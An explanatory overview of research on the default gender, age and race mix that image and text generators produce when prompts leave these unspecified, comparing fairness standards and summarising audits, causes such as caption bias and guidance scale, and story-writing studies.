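# Ideal and realistic fairness in generative models: default demographics, fidelity to real proportions, and steerability

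## What does a generator decide when a prompt does not say who is shown?

Generative models produce new material from a written request, called a prompt. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion produce pictures, and the language models behind chatbots produce text. A prompt rarely describes everything in its output. Someone who types "a doctor" into an image generator gets a doctor with an apparent gender and age, and a skin tone, though the prompt mentioned none of these. A prompt that asks for a person but leaves such attributes open is *underspecified*. The mix of genders, ages, skin tones and ethnicities that a generator produces in response is its *default demographics*. Researchers have argued since about 2022 over what that mix should be, starting from different ideas of what would make it right.

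Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) pointed out in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that English grammar lets a writer mention a boss without specifying the boss's gender. A photograph of a boss, however, will usually suggest one. Prompts leave out other details too. A prompt about a woman eating breakfast beside her pet may not specify the food or the kind of animal, and prompts rarely say that people are wearing clothes, though almost everyone expects it. Filling such gaps is therefore not a fault in itself. Hutchinson and colleagues worried that a system would fill them from correlations in its training data, including stereotypes.

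They considered two ways to handle an ambiguous prompt. "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out" keeps the picture as vague as the words, for example by drawing a boss as a stick figure or from behind. "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out" returns a set of pictures that covers the range of people the words could mean. They thought the second was more practical wherever an application can show several pictures. But a user who asks for one picture of a doctor sees only one doctor, so the range can appear only across many requests, most of them made by other people.

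Text generators can leave a character's demographics unspecified for longer than image generators can. A story can refer to "the doctor" or "they" for a page before using a first name or "she".

### Why a default is a distribution

Most recent image generators are diffusion models. In training, developers add noise to pictures and teach a network to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the network starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture, even if the prompt stays the same. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "implicit decisions" for how a model fills in whatever the prompt omits, such as the colour in "a photo of flowers" or the gender in "a photo of a person", although the model does not deliberate.

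Some of these details take shape visibly late. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a second model to answer questions about the finished picture from the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model from 2024, partway through its 28 steps. Details that the prompt named were about as easy to read early as late. Details that it left out became easier to read as the run went on, with layout and lighting legible early and clothing, hair and colours improving more over the later steps. (A detail that the second model cannot yet read may already be fixed, so the timing is loose.)

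Zaleska and colleagues studied where in the model, rather than when during generation, unprompted attributes are decided. They worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022. These attributes separated most cleanly after the self-attention layers, where parts of the picture exchange information, and less cleanly after the cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. This suggests that default and requested genders arise through partly different mechanisms. If so, a generator's default does not show how well it will follow an instruction.

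A language model works differently but is random in the same sense. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from candidates weighted by probability. If "she" has a probability of 0.3 as the first pronoun in a story about a doctor, about three in ten such stories will use "she" at that point. If the model is set to always choose the most likely token, and that token is "he", it will never write "she" there.

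A default therefore describes how a generator behaves over many runs. A single picture of a male doctor shows only that the generator can produce male doctors. Small batches can also mislead. If a generator is equally likely to draw a man or a woman, about a third of batches of ten pictures will be split seven to three or more unevenly.

*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) draws a matching distinction between harms. Some appear only in the aggregate, as when one group is repeatedly shown as leaders and another as smiling faces, though no single output is objectionable. Others occur in a single output, such as a demeaning caricature. A group can also be harmed by omission, when it never appears or appears only with another group's features. Default demographics are relevant to aggregate harms and, where a group's share falls to zero,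 to omission, but not to demeaning caricatures.

### Counting people who do not exist

Measuring a default requires labeling the generated figures. A generated doctor has no gender identity, date of birth or ancestry, so researchers count *perceived attributes*, meaning the gender, age or skin tone that a viewer or an automatic classifier assigns. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) therefore write of "female-appearing" persons in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, and note that outward appearance is not enough to establish gender. In generated text, the labels are based on pronouns, names or stated ages.

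Zaleska and colleagues use a common procedure. They generate pictures from an underspecified prompt, run a classifier over them and record its labels. In their evaluation, the classifier assigned each figure one of two genders, one of three age bands and one of four races, even if none of them fit. Population statistics mostly rest on what people report about themselves or their households, so comparing the labels with those statistics means comparing appearance with self-description.

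For a given group and prompt, the generated share, *q*, is the fraction of outputs showing a person who appears to belong to the group. The base rate, *b*, is the group's real share of a stated population. The equal share, *u*, is 1/*k* when there are *k* groups, such as one half for two genders or one third for three age bands.

Only *q* depends on the generator, but *b* depends on which population someone chooses to count, and the equal share *u* depends on which categories they choose. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, put women at roughly 10% of the chief executives of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. *b* would change if they counted the heads of all companies, or those of another country. Zaleska and colleagues use the age bands 0–19, 20–59 and 60 or over, so equal shares would make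 a third of all doctors 19 or younger.

### Three standards and a fourth option

*Equal representation*, which some papers call ideal fairness, requires *q* = *u* for every group under an underspecified prompt. Friedrich and colleagues adopt it as their working definition. Under it, a model should generate equal proportions of female-appearing and male-appearing firefighters, teachers and other workers, regardless of the actual proportions in those jobs.

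*Demographic fidelity* requires *q* = *b*. "Fidelity" here means closeness to real proportions, not picture quality. Richter and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two standards with the prompt "Generate ten pictures of CEOs". Five of the ten are women under equal representation, and one is under demographic fidelity. The two standards give the same result only where *b* equals *u*.

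*Steerability* concerns how reliably a generator departs from its default when a user asks for something else, and how much quality it loses in doing so. It sets no value of *q* for the bare prompt. The hardest case is a *counter-stereotypical prompt* such as "a male nurse", where a steerable generator brings the share of men close to 1 without making worse pictures. An instruction can also name a mix. Fair Diffusion, a tool built by Friedrich and colleagues, lets a user set 50/50, 70/30 or the occupational statistics of a country. Steerability is therefore both a standard of its own and a means of meeting either of the other two.

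The three standards concern separate questions of what should be, what is and what can be brought about. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents IRIS, a benchmark built around them.

A fourth option, which Richter and colleagues call *substantive equality*, deliberately gives an under-represented group more than an equal share, as in affirmative action. In the example with ten CEOs, all ten would be women, although their analysis counts any share above half. With two genders, this means *q* > *u* for the group whose *b* is below *u*. Friedrich and colleagues had suggested that temporary over-representation, for instance in advertisements, might raise awareness of discrimination. They also mentioned gradually reducing an existing over-representation so that people get used to new proportions. During this transition, *q* lies between *b* and *u* and meets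 neither standard.

Hardly anyone has measured substantive equality. Richter and colleagues found that the literature on image generation discusses it but that researchers have not applied it. Their one deployed example is Google's Gemini, which ended up diversifying historical figures. The term can also mislead, because Sandra Wachter and her co-authors, whom Richter and colleagues cite, use it for something else and warn against confusing it with positive action.

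### Why the literature has no single definition

Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, surveyed work from 2022 to 2025 and found no single definition of fairness. They sort the definitions into three families. The first, demographic parity, is the same as equal representation, and the second, proportional representation, is the same as demographic fidelity. The third, performance parity, requires a model to work equally well for every group, for example by matching prompts for women as closely as prompts for men. Steerability is not among the families. Performance parity overlaps with it, because a generator that draws male nurses badly fails both, but performance parity does not require a generator to depart from its default when a prompt asks it to.

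Some of the confusion comes from how papers use the words "bias" and "fairness". Smith and colleagues want "bias" to mean a measured disparity and "fairness" to mean a norm that someone is prepared to defend. On that usage, "*q* is 0.1" reports a bias, and "*q* ought to be 0.5" is a claim about fairness. Many papers shift from one to the other, and the survey found their targets "largely undefended". The lack of defense seems the more serious problem, because an author who measures distance from 50/50 takes a position on whether base rates matter, even without arguing for it.

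They also distinguish between *target fairness*, where an evaluation specifies an ideal and measures the distance to it, and *threshold fairness*, where it also sets how much distance is acceptable. The distinction is hard to apply in practice. They classify an audit by Ranjita Naik and Besmira Nushi as target fairness in one passage of the survey and list it among the examples of threshold fairness in another. A threshold must also allow for chance. Friedrich and colleagues set a band of four percentage points on either side of 50%. With 500 pictures per prompt, the number that Zaleska and colleagues generate, a perfectly balanced generator would fall outside that band about 7% of the time.

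Philosophers had met a version of this disagreement before image generators existed. In *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018) considered whether the crowd at a Sikh festival in Vancouver was diverse. It was not diverse in the *egalitarian* sense (an even spread over categories), because nearly everyone belonged to one religion. It was diverse in the *representative* sense (a match with a reference population), because the main Sikh sects were there in proportion to their numbers in North America. It was also diverse in the *normic* sense (distance from whatever a society treats as the norm), because most of the crowd, unlike most Canadians, were not Christian.

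Egalitarian and representative diversity correspond directly to equal representation and demographic fidelity. Once the categories are set, egalitarian diversity depends only on the group itself. Representative diversity also depends on which outside population the group is compared with. Steel and colleagues note that an engineering faculty might match the gender mix of recent engineering PhDs but not that of undergraduates. Normic diversity is closest to substantive equality, though the match is loose because normic diversity describes a group, while substantive equality is a policy with a remedial purpose. A group drawn entirely from outside the norm has the most normic diversity possible, so ten women CEOs score the maximum on this measure and the minimum on the egalitarian one. Steerability has no counterpart because it is not a property of a group of people.

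Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, saw a gap between machine-learning work on measuring diversity and this older research on what the word means. The gap matters in practice because a developer who tells a model to show "diverse doctors" could mean any of the three meanings.

Engelmann and Susser reject accuracy as the standard for judging depictions. They argue that many groups have no stable boundary against which to check a depiction, that nobody has clear authority to rule on what misrepresents them, and that even an accurate depiction can help keep a harmful hierarchy in place. They would ask instead whether a depiction is just, meaning whether it lets the people it shows take part in society as equals. The first two objections have less force against a narrow count such as women among US nurses, for which official statistics exist.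 The third applies in full, and it is the main reason someone might accept every figure for *b* and still refuse to use it as a target. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) takes a more procedural approach and makes the target an explicit input that others can inspect and audit, rather than an assumption built into a metric, though this does not settle which target is right.

### One prompt or a pool of prompts

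Whether a generator meets a fairness standard depends on whether the standard is applied to each prompt or to a collection of prompts. Suppose a generator shows women in 10% of its pictures of doctors and 90% of its pictures of nurses. If the two sets are pooled in equal numbers, women appear in half the pictures. The generator satisfies equal representation over the pool but is far from it on each prompt. Errors against base rates can also cancel out when prompts are pooled.

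*Runtime Monitoring and Enforcement of Conditional Fairness in Generative AIs* (2024) judges sequences of images for one concept at a time, so a system can pass when asked for one kind of person and fail when asked for another. One of its criteria requires only that every group eventually appear in the sequence, which is much weaker than requiring equal shares.

Pooling occupations is still useful, but only when their deviations point the same way. If women fall five points short of their base rate in each of fifty occupations, a hundred pictures per occupation will rarely reveal the shortfall in any single one, while the pooled five thousand will show it plainly. Deviations in opposite directions, such as those for nurses and doctors, can cancel out, so Friedrich and colleagues split their 150 occupations into those that lean male and those that lean female and report a median for each group.

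## Whom do image generators show by default, and why?

OpenAI counted the people that two of its image generators drew from underspecified prompts and published the results in *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. The older generator, DALL·E 3, is a diffusion model from 2023. Its successor of March 2025, 4o image generation, is autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. Some prompts asked for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and others for a group, such as three construction workers.

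| Perceived attribute | DALL·E 3, individuals | 4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Female | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
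| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both systems drew mostly men and mostly white people. The newer one was more varied overall, but the share of individuals who were East Asian fell from 7% to 2%. The share of people with very dark skin rounds to zero everywhere. OpenAI gave no figures for age.

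Pictures of groups were closer to balance than pictures of individuals. A picture of three people has room for a woman beside two men, while a picture of one doctor must show one or the other, so even a moderate leaning toward men may win nearly every time. The two sets of prompts also asked for different kinds of people, though, and OpenAI does not separate the two effects. (DALL·E 3's gender shares for groups add up to only 96%, without explanation.)

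OpenAI published these shares for information only and considers its scores for the diversity of results more useful. This is reasonable, because the shares pool all the prompts and so do not show how skewed the results are for each one. OpenAI gave examples of its prompts but not the full list, so outsiders cannot repeat the count.

### What is known about newer systems

In the addendum, OpenAI said that more work was needed and that it would keep refining the results in the coming months. Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, contains a demographic evaluation, so they do not show whether it succeeded. They cover topics such as how often the safeguards stop sexual, violent or hateful pictures, and whether a generated diagram could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI may have run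 demographic tests without publishing them.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026), an outside audit, tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (also known as Nano Banana) as of 28 January 2026. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri generated 400 pictures per prompt from each model, 3,200 in all, and ran an automatic classifier on the faces.

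The two models had opposite gender defaults. Women made up 93.7% of the people in Gemini's pictures, and men made up 70.6% of those in GPT's. Both models showed mostly white people, at about 96% and 97% respectively. The classifier labeled no face in Gemini's 1,600 pictures Black or Asian, and it labeled 38 of GPT's faces Black and 6 Asian. The average person looked 26 or 27 years old in Gemini's pictures and about 32 in GPT's.

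GPT's 70.6% is an average over four prompts with very different results. Men made up 99.2% of its pictures of "a human being", 92.0% for "an individual", 63.7% for "a person" and only 27.5% for "someone". Most people would treat these phrases as interchangeable. Gemini drew at least 86% women whichever phrase Balestri used.

The figures for GPT Image 1.5 (97% white) and 4o (67% white) cannot show whether OpenAI's models have become less diverse. They come from different prompts and classifiers, and a chat product may add hidden instructions to what the user types. OpenAI has also released two newer generations since the audit.

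Models that anyone can download are easier to study. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) audited four Western and four Chinese models released between 2023 and 2025. They generated 1,000 faces per model from a prompt for a photorealistic, front-facing portrait of a person, and another 1,000 for each of six emotions, 56,000 in total. The table gives the results for the prompt that named no emotion.

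| Model | Under 40 | Women | Black | Black women under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteus V0.3 | 91.6% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.1% | 12.7% | 20.1% | 1.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 97.4% | 17.2% | 13.9% | 0.6% |
| FLUX-Schnell | 78.5% | 36.0% | 8.8% | 1.9% |
| Kolors | 93.0% | 46.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Wan2.1 | 98.1% | 47.2% | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 94.9% | 82.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
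| SANA 1.5 | 100.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Four of these eight models default to men, as image generators are commonly said to do, while two default to women and two are close to even. The default to youth is more consistent. People under 40 are about 63% of the world's population but at least 78% of every model's faces. Most of the models, including most of the Chinese ones, also over-represent white people, though about 90% of Hunyuan-DiT's faces are Asian.

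Counting one attribute at a time can hide how rarely a group appears. If age, gender and race varied independently in Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, 2.3% of its faces would be young Black women, but only 0.6% were. Wan2.1 drew more young Black women than any other model, but still fewer than the 9.3% expected from its own age, gender and race proportions. Wei and colleagues also report shortfalls for FLUX-Schnell and Qwen-Image, but these could be due to chance in a sample of 1,000.

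Adding an emotion to the prompt changed the age, race and gender of the people shown. When the prompt asked for an angry person, the share of faces aged 20 to 39, averaged over the eight models, fell from 80.3% to 40.4%, while the share aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5% to 53.8%. Asking for a disgusted person raised the white share from 49.0% to 81.4%. Sadness and fear, which people tend to associate with women, raised the male share from about 58% to roughly 74%. The language of the prompt can also matter. Women made up 46.2% of the people Kolors drew from English prompts and 0.3% from Chinese prompts, though the Chinese wording did not indicate gender. Kolors was the only one of the four Chinese models to change in this way.

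These results make it hard to say that a model has a single default. A measured default applies to a particular model and prompt wording, and a small change in either can reverse it.

### Uneven training pictures

The training data for commercial image generators are not public, so research into causes relies on open models, often old ones. Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a public collection of pictures and captions from the web. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic tools to find and label nearly 200 million human figures in a version with about 400 million picture-caption pairs. About 42% of the figures were men and 35% were women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. White people made up about 28%, four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. The classifier could not determine race for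 more than half of the figures.

An imbalance of 42 to 35 is too small to explain why a generator draws nine out of ten engineers as men. For a prompt such as "a sailor", the people shown in training pictures with "sailor" in the caption matter more. Girrbach and colleagues calculated the share of women in such pictures for a large set of words for people, from occupations to social roles. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, both from 2022, to generate 100 pictures for each word. In a linear fit, the share of women in the training pictures explained 64% of the variation between words in the share of women generated by one model, and 63% for the other.

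That result means the training pictures largely predict which words a model will treat as male and which as female. It does not mean that the data cause 64% of the bias, and a line could fit equally well if the model exaggerated every imbalance it had learned. The two models also learned from subsets of a larger LAION collection, for which LAION-400M is a stand-in. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared alongside people who were not white.

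### Captions that state gender when it is unusual

Whether models exaggerate their training data had been in dispute for some time. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared training pictures with generated ones for 62 occupations, mainly in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each occupation they computed

*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|,

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures. A positive *A* means that the model moved further from an even split than its data. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those the model drew, so *A* is 40 − 25, or 15 points. The average over all occupations and four wordings of the prompt was 12.57 points, which looks like strong amplification.

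But the training captions differed from the test prompts. Researchers studying gender bias deliberately leave gender out of prompts such as "a mechanic". Web captions often include it, especially when the person is not who readers would expect. Among the training pictures of mechanics, captions specified gender for 68% of those showing women and 30% of those showing men.

Suppose 20 of 100 pictures of mechanics show women. At those two rates, the captions leave out gender for about 6 of the women and 56 of the men, so women make up about 10% of the pictures whose captions don't mention gender, but 20% of all the pictures. A model that perfectly learned which pictures go with the word "mechanic" alone would therefore show women about 10% of the time. Anyone who compared its output with the full set would conclude that it had amplified a stereotype.

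Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with better-matched captions. Leaving out captions with explicit gender words reduced the average gap from 12.57 points to 8.66. Choosing captions that also resembled the prompts in wording reduced it to 4.35. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, the gap was 0.68 points, but this understates the amplification because some captions specify gender, as in "female mechanic". For captions without gender words, the gap was 2.05 points. Some amplification therefore remained, and after the matching it was still statistically distinguishable from zero for two of the four prompts.

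This changed the explanation for the skew, but someone who types "an engineer" still gets a man nine times out of ten. The skew comes less from the training process than from the way people write captions. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble real prompts, which might help. The later LAION-400M study counted every caption containing a word, whether or not it stated gender. Its training shares therefore still include the mismatch between captions and prompts, which may be one reason the straight line leaves a third of the variation unexplained.

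### Sampling settings that favor the typical

Another part of the skew arises after training, when the model draws a picture. Most diffusion models use a technique called *guidance*. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt. The difference between the two is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture, and the software multiplies it by a number called the guidance scale. A scale of 1 leaves the prediction made with the user's prompt unchanged. Higher values make pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less.

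Guidance is meant to sample from a distribution proportional to *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y*|*x*)^*w*, where *x* is a picture, *y* the prompt and *w* the scale. Here *p*(*x*) is how common the picture is without a prompt, and *p*(*y*|*x*) is how well the prompt fits it. Because *w* is an exponent, small differences in fit grow quickly as it rises. Suppose men and women are equally common without a prompt, and "engineer" fits every picture of a man 1.5 times as well as every picture of a woman. Men are then 60% of the engineers at a scale of 1, about 84% at a scale of 4 and 94% at a scale of 7, even though the model has learned only a modest association.

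Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured the effect of guidance scale in Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and an open version of FLUX.2, a much more recent model. They generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. In FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points on average, depending only on the scale. At the most skewed scale, the average occupation was 44.3 points away from an even split, or roughly 94 to 6. Since the average variation was 15.9 points, the average occupation stayed at least 28 points away from an even split at every scale, so guidance worsens a skew already in the model.

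Higher guidance shifted images toward men more than toward women. For 25 occupations and four prompt wordings, Kim and colleagues checked whether it increased the share of each occupation's majority gender in the US workforce. In FLUX.2, it did so in 96.2% of cases for mostly male occupations and 39.6% for mostly female ones. In Stable Diffusion 3, the difference was small, at 75.0% for mostly male occupations and 70.8% for mostly female ones.

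Kim and colleagues attribute the push toward men to guidance, which moves the picture away from the model's prediction for an empty prompt. With an empty prompt, these models lean toward women, so guidance moves the picture toward men. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt toward "male" and changed nothing else, the difference in strength between the push toward men and the push toward women shrank from 8.2 points to 4.7 in FLUX.2 and almost vanished in Stable Diffusion 3. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation in training data, because changing the suspected cause changed the effect. The finding applies to diffusion models with this kind of guidance and is weak evidence about an autoregressive system such as 4o.

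### Where the skew grows inside two models

Some newer systems join a language model to an image decoder, which draws the picture, so that one model can both answer questions about pictures and make them. Zhao and colleagues tested seven of these in IRIS and found that they tended to be less balanced than dedicated image generators. On representation disparity, a score that runs from 0 when all groups are equally frequent to 1 when only one appears, BLIP3-o scored 0.98 for gender and Harmon 0.90, compared with 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Both BLIP3-o and Harmon were comparatively good at recognizing occupations in pictures of different groups, which suggested that the imbalance arose somewhere between reading the prompt and finishing the picture.

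In BLIP3-o, a language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and a *projection layer* translates that list into a form that a diffusion decoder can use. Zhao and colleagues compared the numbers for "a doctor", "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" before and after this layer. The numbers for "a female doctor" were 1.07 times as far from those for "a doctor" as the numbers for "a male doctor" were before the layer, and 1.49 times as far after it. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives a distortion of 1.39, where 1 would mean no change. Across ten occupations, the distortion averaged about 1.4, ranging from 1.11 for carpenters to 1.79 for guitarists.

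All ten values are above 1, so the layer seems to pull the plain occupation closer to its male version. But none of the ten occupations is typically female, as nurse is, so it is impossible to tell whether the layer exaggerates stereotypes or simply favors men.

The evidence that the earlier parts of BLIP3-o are not the source of the bias is weaker. Zhao and colleagues report a bias below 0.06 there, which is true of the average in their text test but not of every occupation, since the figure for machinists is 0.11. They also found that different wordings of the same request, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "an image of a man who is a doctor", produced nearly identical numbers, with a similarity of about 0.97 out of 1. They interpret this as evidence that the language model passes a monotonous, stereotyped request to the decoder. But the wordings mean the same thing, so a good model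 should produce similar numbers for them.

In Harmon, by contrast, the projection layer appeared to reduce the bias. The bias grew later, in a decoder that builds the picture in steps, each depending on what is already there. Zhao and colleagues measured how far the unfinished picture leaned toward one gender at each step, and found that the lean grew rapidly within the first ten. They call this a snowball effect, in which a slight early lean shapes the next step and so grows larger.

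The researchers did not alter the suspected part of either model and check whether the finished pictures became more balanced, a test Kim and colleagues did run with the empty prompt. The probes therefore show where a skew becomes visible, which may not be where it starts. If the researchers are right, a repair that works for BLIP3-o would do little for Harmon, where the projection layer already pushes the other way.

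## Whom do text generators write about by default?

When a user asks a language model for a story about a lawyer or a software engineer, the main character is likely to be a woman, whereas image generators have mostly drawn engineers as men. The evidence on stories about working people comes from models of 2024 and early 2025. In the broadest test, *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story about a person in a given occupation and include the character's full name. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, each in a fresh conversation. Software inferred gender from the names, matching human labels in 98.8% of a sample of 3,000.

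At least 80% of the characters were female in 35 occupations, while only 5 occupations had at least 80% male characters. These counts seem to include only occupations that reached 80% in all ten models, because Chen and colleagues also report that the median male share was below 20% in every model. Each model must have made more than 80% of the characters female in at least half of the occupations.

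Chen and colleagues found that the stories over-represented women compared with both US labor data and a 2003 survey of how male or female people thought each job was. The median occupation was 47.3% male in the labor data and 56.5% male in the survey. Averaged over occupations, the models' male share was 14 to 29 percentage points below the labor data and 19 to 35 points below the survey ratings.

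### More women in the same order

The order of the occupations, from most female to most male, still looked familiar. Chen and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of occupations and checks whether two lists rank them the same way:

*τ* = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

A *τ* of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For GPT-4o mini, *τ* was 0.59 against the labor data and 0.67 against the survey ratings. Ignoring ties, the model ordered about 80% of pairs the same way as the labor data and 84% the same way as the ratings. All ten models matched the ratings more closely than the labor data.

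The average share of female characters a model writes can change a lot without changing how occupations rank by that share. Suppose a model makes 90%, 50% and 10% of the characters female in three occupations, and a later change multiplies the odds of a female character by six. The shares become 98%, 86% and 40%. The average rises from 50% to about 75%, but the occupations stay in the same order.

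The evidence that models follow stereotypes more closely than reality is weaker than the evidence that they write about too many women. The gap in *τ* was only 0.03 to 0.12. The labor data also combine writers and authors into one figure, while the survey rated them separately. This coarser grouping could lower the agreement with the labor data for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

In an earlier test, one model overrepresented women in some jobs and men in others, which a uniform push toward women could not explain. Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav (2024), in *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models for "an inspiring story" about people in 20 professions, with 100 stories per profession from each model. Men made up 1% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's software engineers (80% in US labor data), 1% of its lawyers (61%) and 6% of its chief executives (69%). Claude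 3 Opus wrote no male software engineers or chief executives, but all of its butchers and farmers were men. In the US workforce, men hold 72–73% of butcher and farmer jobs, a smaller share than in software engineering, so the model reversed the real order. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus both wrote almost no male nurses.

The word "inspiring" may have favored characters who overcome obstacles, which nobody checked. But the surplus of women was not limited to admirable roles. When Mirza and colleagues asked for stories about people who had committed crimes, Gemini 1.5 Pro made 96% of the offenders female for every crime except murder. FBI figures put men at 74% for driving under the influence and 64% for fraud. (This prompt asked for the offender's gender, race and age "so that my government can help them", which may have invited sympathetic characters.)

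*Gender representation of health care professionals in large language model-generated stories* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama with nearly 50,000 prompts. According to Euronews (2024), 98% of the nurses in the stories were women, whatever seniority or personality the prompt gave them. This fits a familiar stereotype, but women were also over-represented among doctors and surgeons.

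### One story or a list of stories

Models produced a much more even gender mix when they wrote many stories at once. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo to write 24 stories in a single request for each of 25 broad occupational groups, and to give every character a gender and an ethnicity. Women made up 51.5% of each model's characters. Claude's stories still leaned slightly toward women, who outnumbered men in 44% of the groups and were outnumbered by them in 12%.

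These results do not show that newer models had corrected the overshoot. Asking for a gender draws attention to it. A model writing the tenth story in a list can also take the first nine into account, while each of Chen and colleagues' stories was written separately. Similarly, OpenAI's pictures of groups were closer to balance than its pictures of individuals.

The ethnic split was less even. All three models over-represented people of Asian and Pacific Islander descent, especially in science, health care and management, and under-represented people of African and of Hispanic or Latino descent. But Dimgba and colleagues measured this against an equal share of 25% for each of four groups. By the US figures they cite, African Americans are 13.6% of the population and Hispanics and Latinos 19.1%, so either group could fall below 25% and still exceed its share of the population.

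### Talking animals

Women appear often in generated stories about jobs, but very few animal characters are female. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models write up to three sentences continuing a line in which an animal says it must go somewhere. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. They ran each combination 50 times, collected 23,800 stories and classified them by the pronouns used for the animal.

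Two sets of human writing offer a comparison. Walsh and three journalists had gathered both for The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025). They recorded the gender of more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular children's books, and had 1,327 readers complete nearly the same line about a river. The last column of the table leaves out characters without a stated gender.

| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered characters |
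|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Survey respondents | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| Children's books | 2.6% | 66.1% | 31.3% | 32% |

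The stories nearly always called characters without a gender "it" or "the bear". Only two of the 23,800 stories used "they" for a single animal. Temperature and destination made little difference, and even when the destination was the kitchen, only 1.8% of the animals were female.

Finkley and colleagues calculate that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal, but this compares the models' stories about all four destinations with a survey that used only the river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, so the gap for the river alone is closer to five times. The books are harder to compare because an author who follows a character for thirty pages can't easily avoid pronouns. But among gendered characters, about one in three was female in the books, one in four in the survey, and one in twenty in the models' stories.

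The characters' gender depended heavily on their species. The models wrote 8 female bears in 3,400 stories, while 11.2% of the survey's bears were female. More than half of the models' female characters were cats. Cats, ducks and birds also lean female in the books, whereas frogs and wolves are male more than 90% of the time, according to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026). The models did not reproduce the female lean for birds, since they left 96% of them without a gender.

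Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral language contributes to this erasure. The river stories give some support, since the models' male share was about a fifth lower than the survey's while their female share was about four-fifths lower, as if "it" had mostly replaced "she". But the differences between models suggest the opposite. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often and had the most balanced mix among the characters it did gender, while GPT-5.1 avoided gender least and had one of the least balanced mixes. It is well established that these models write very few female animals, but not that neutral language is the cause.

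### What is the base rate for a bear?

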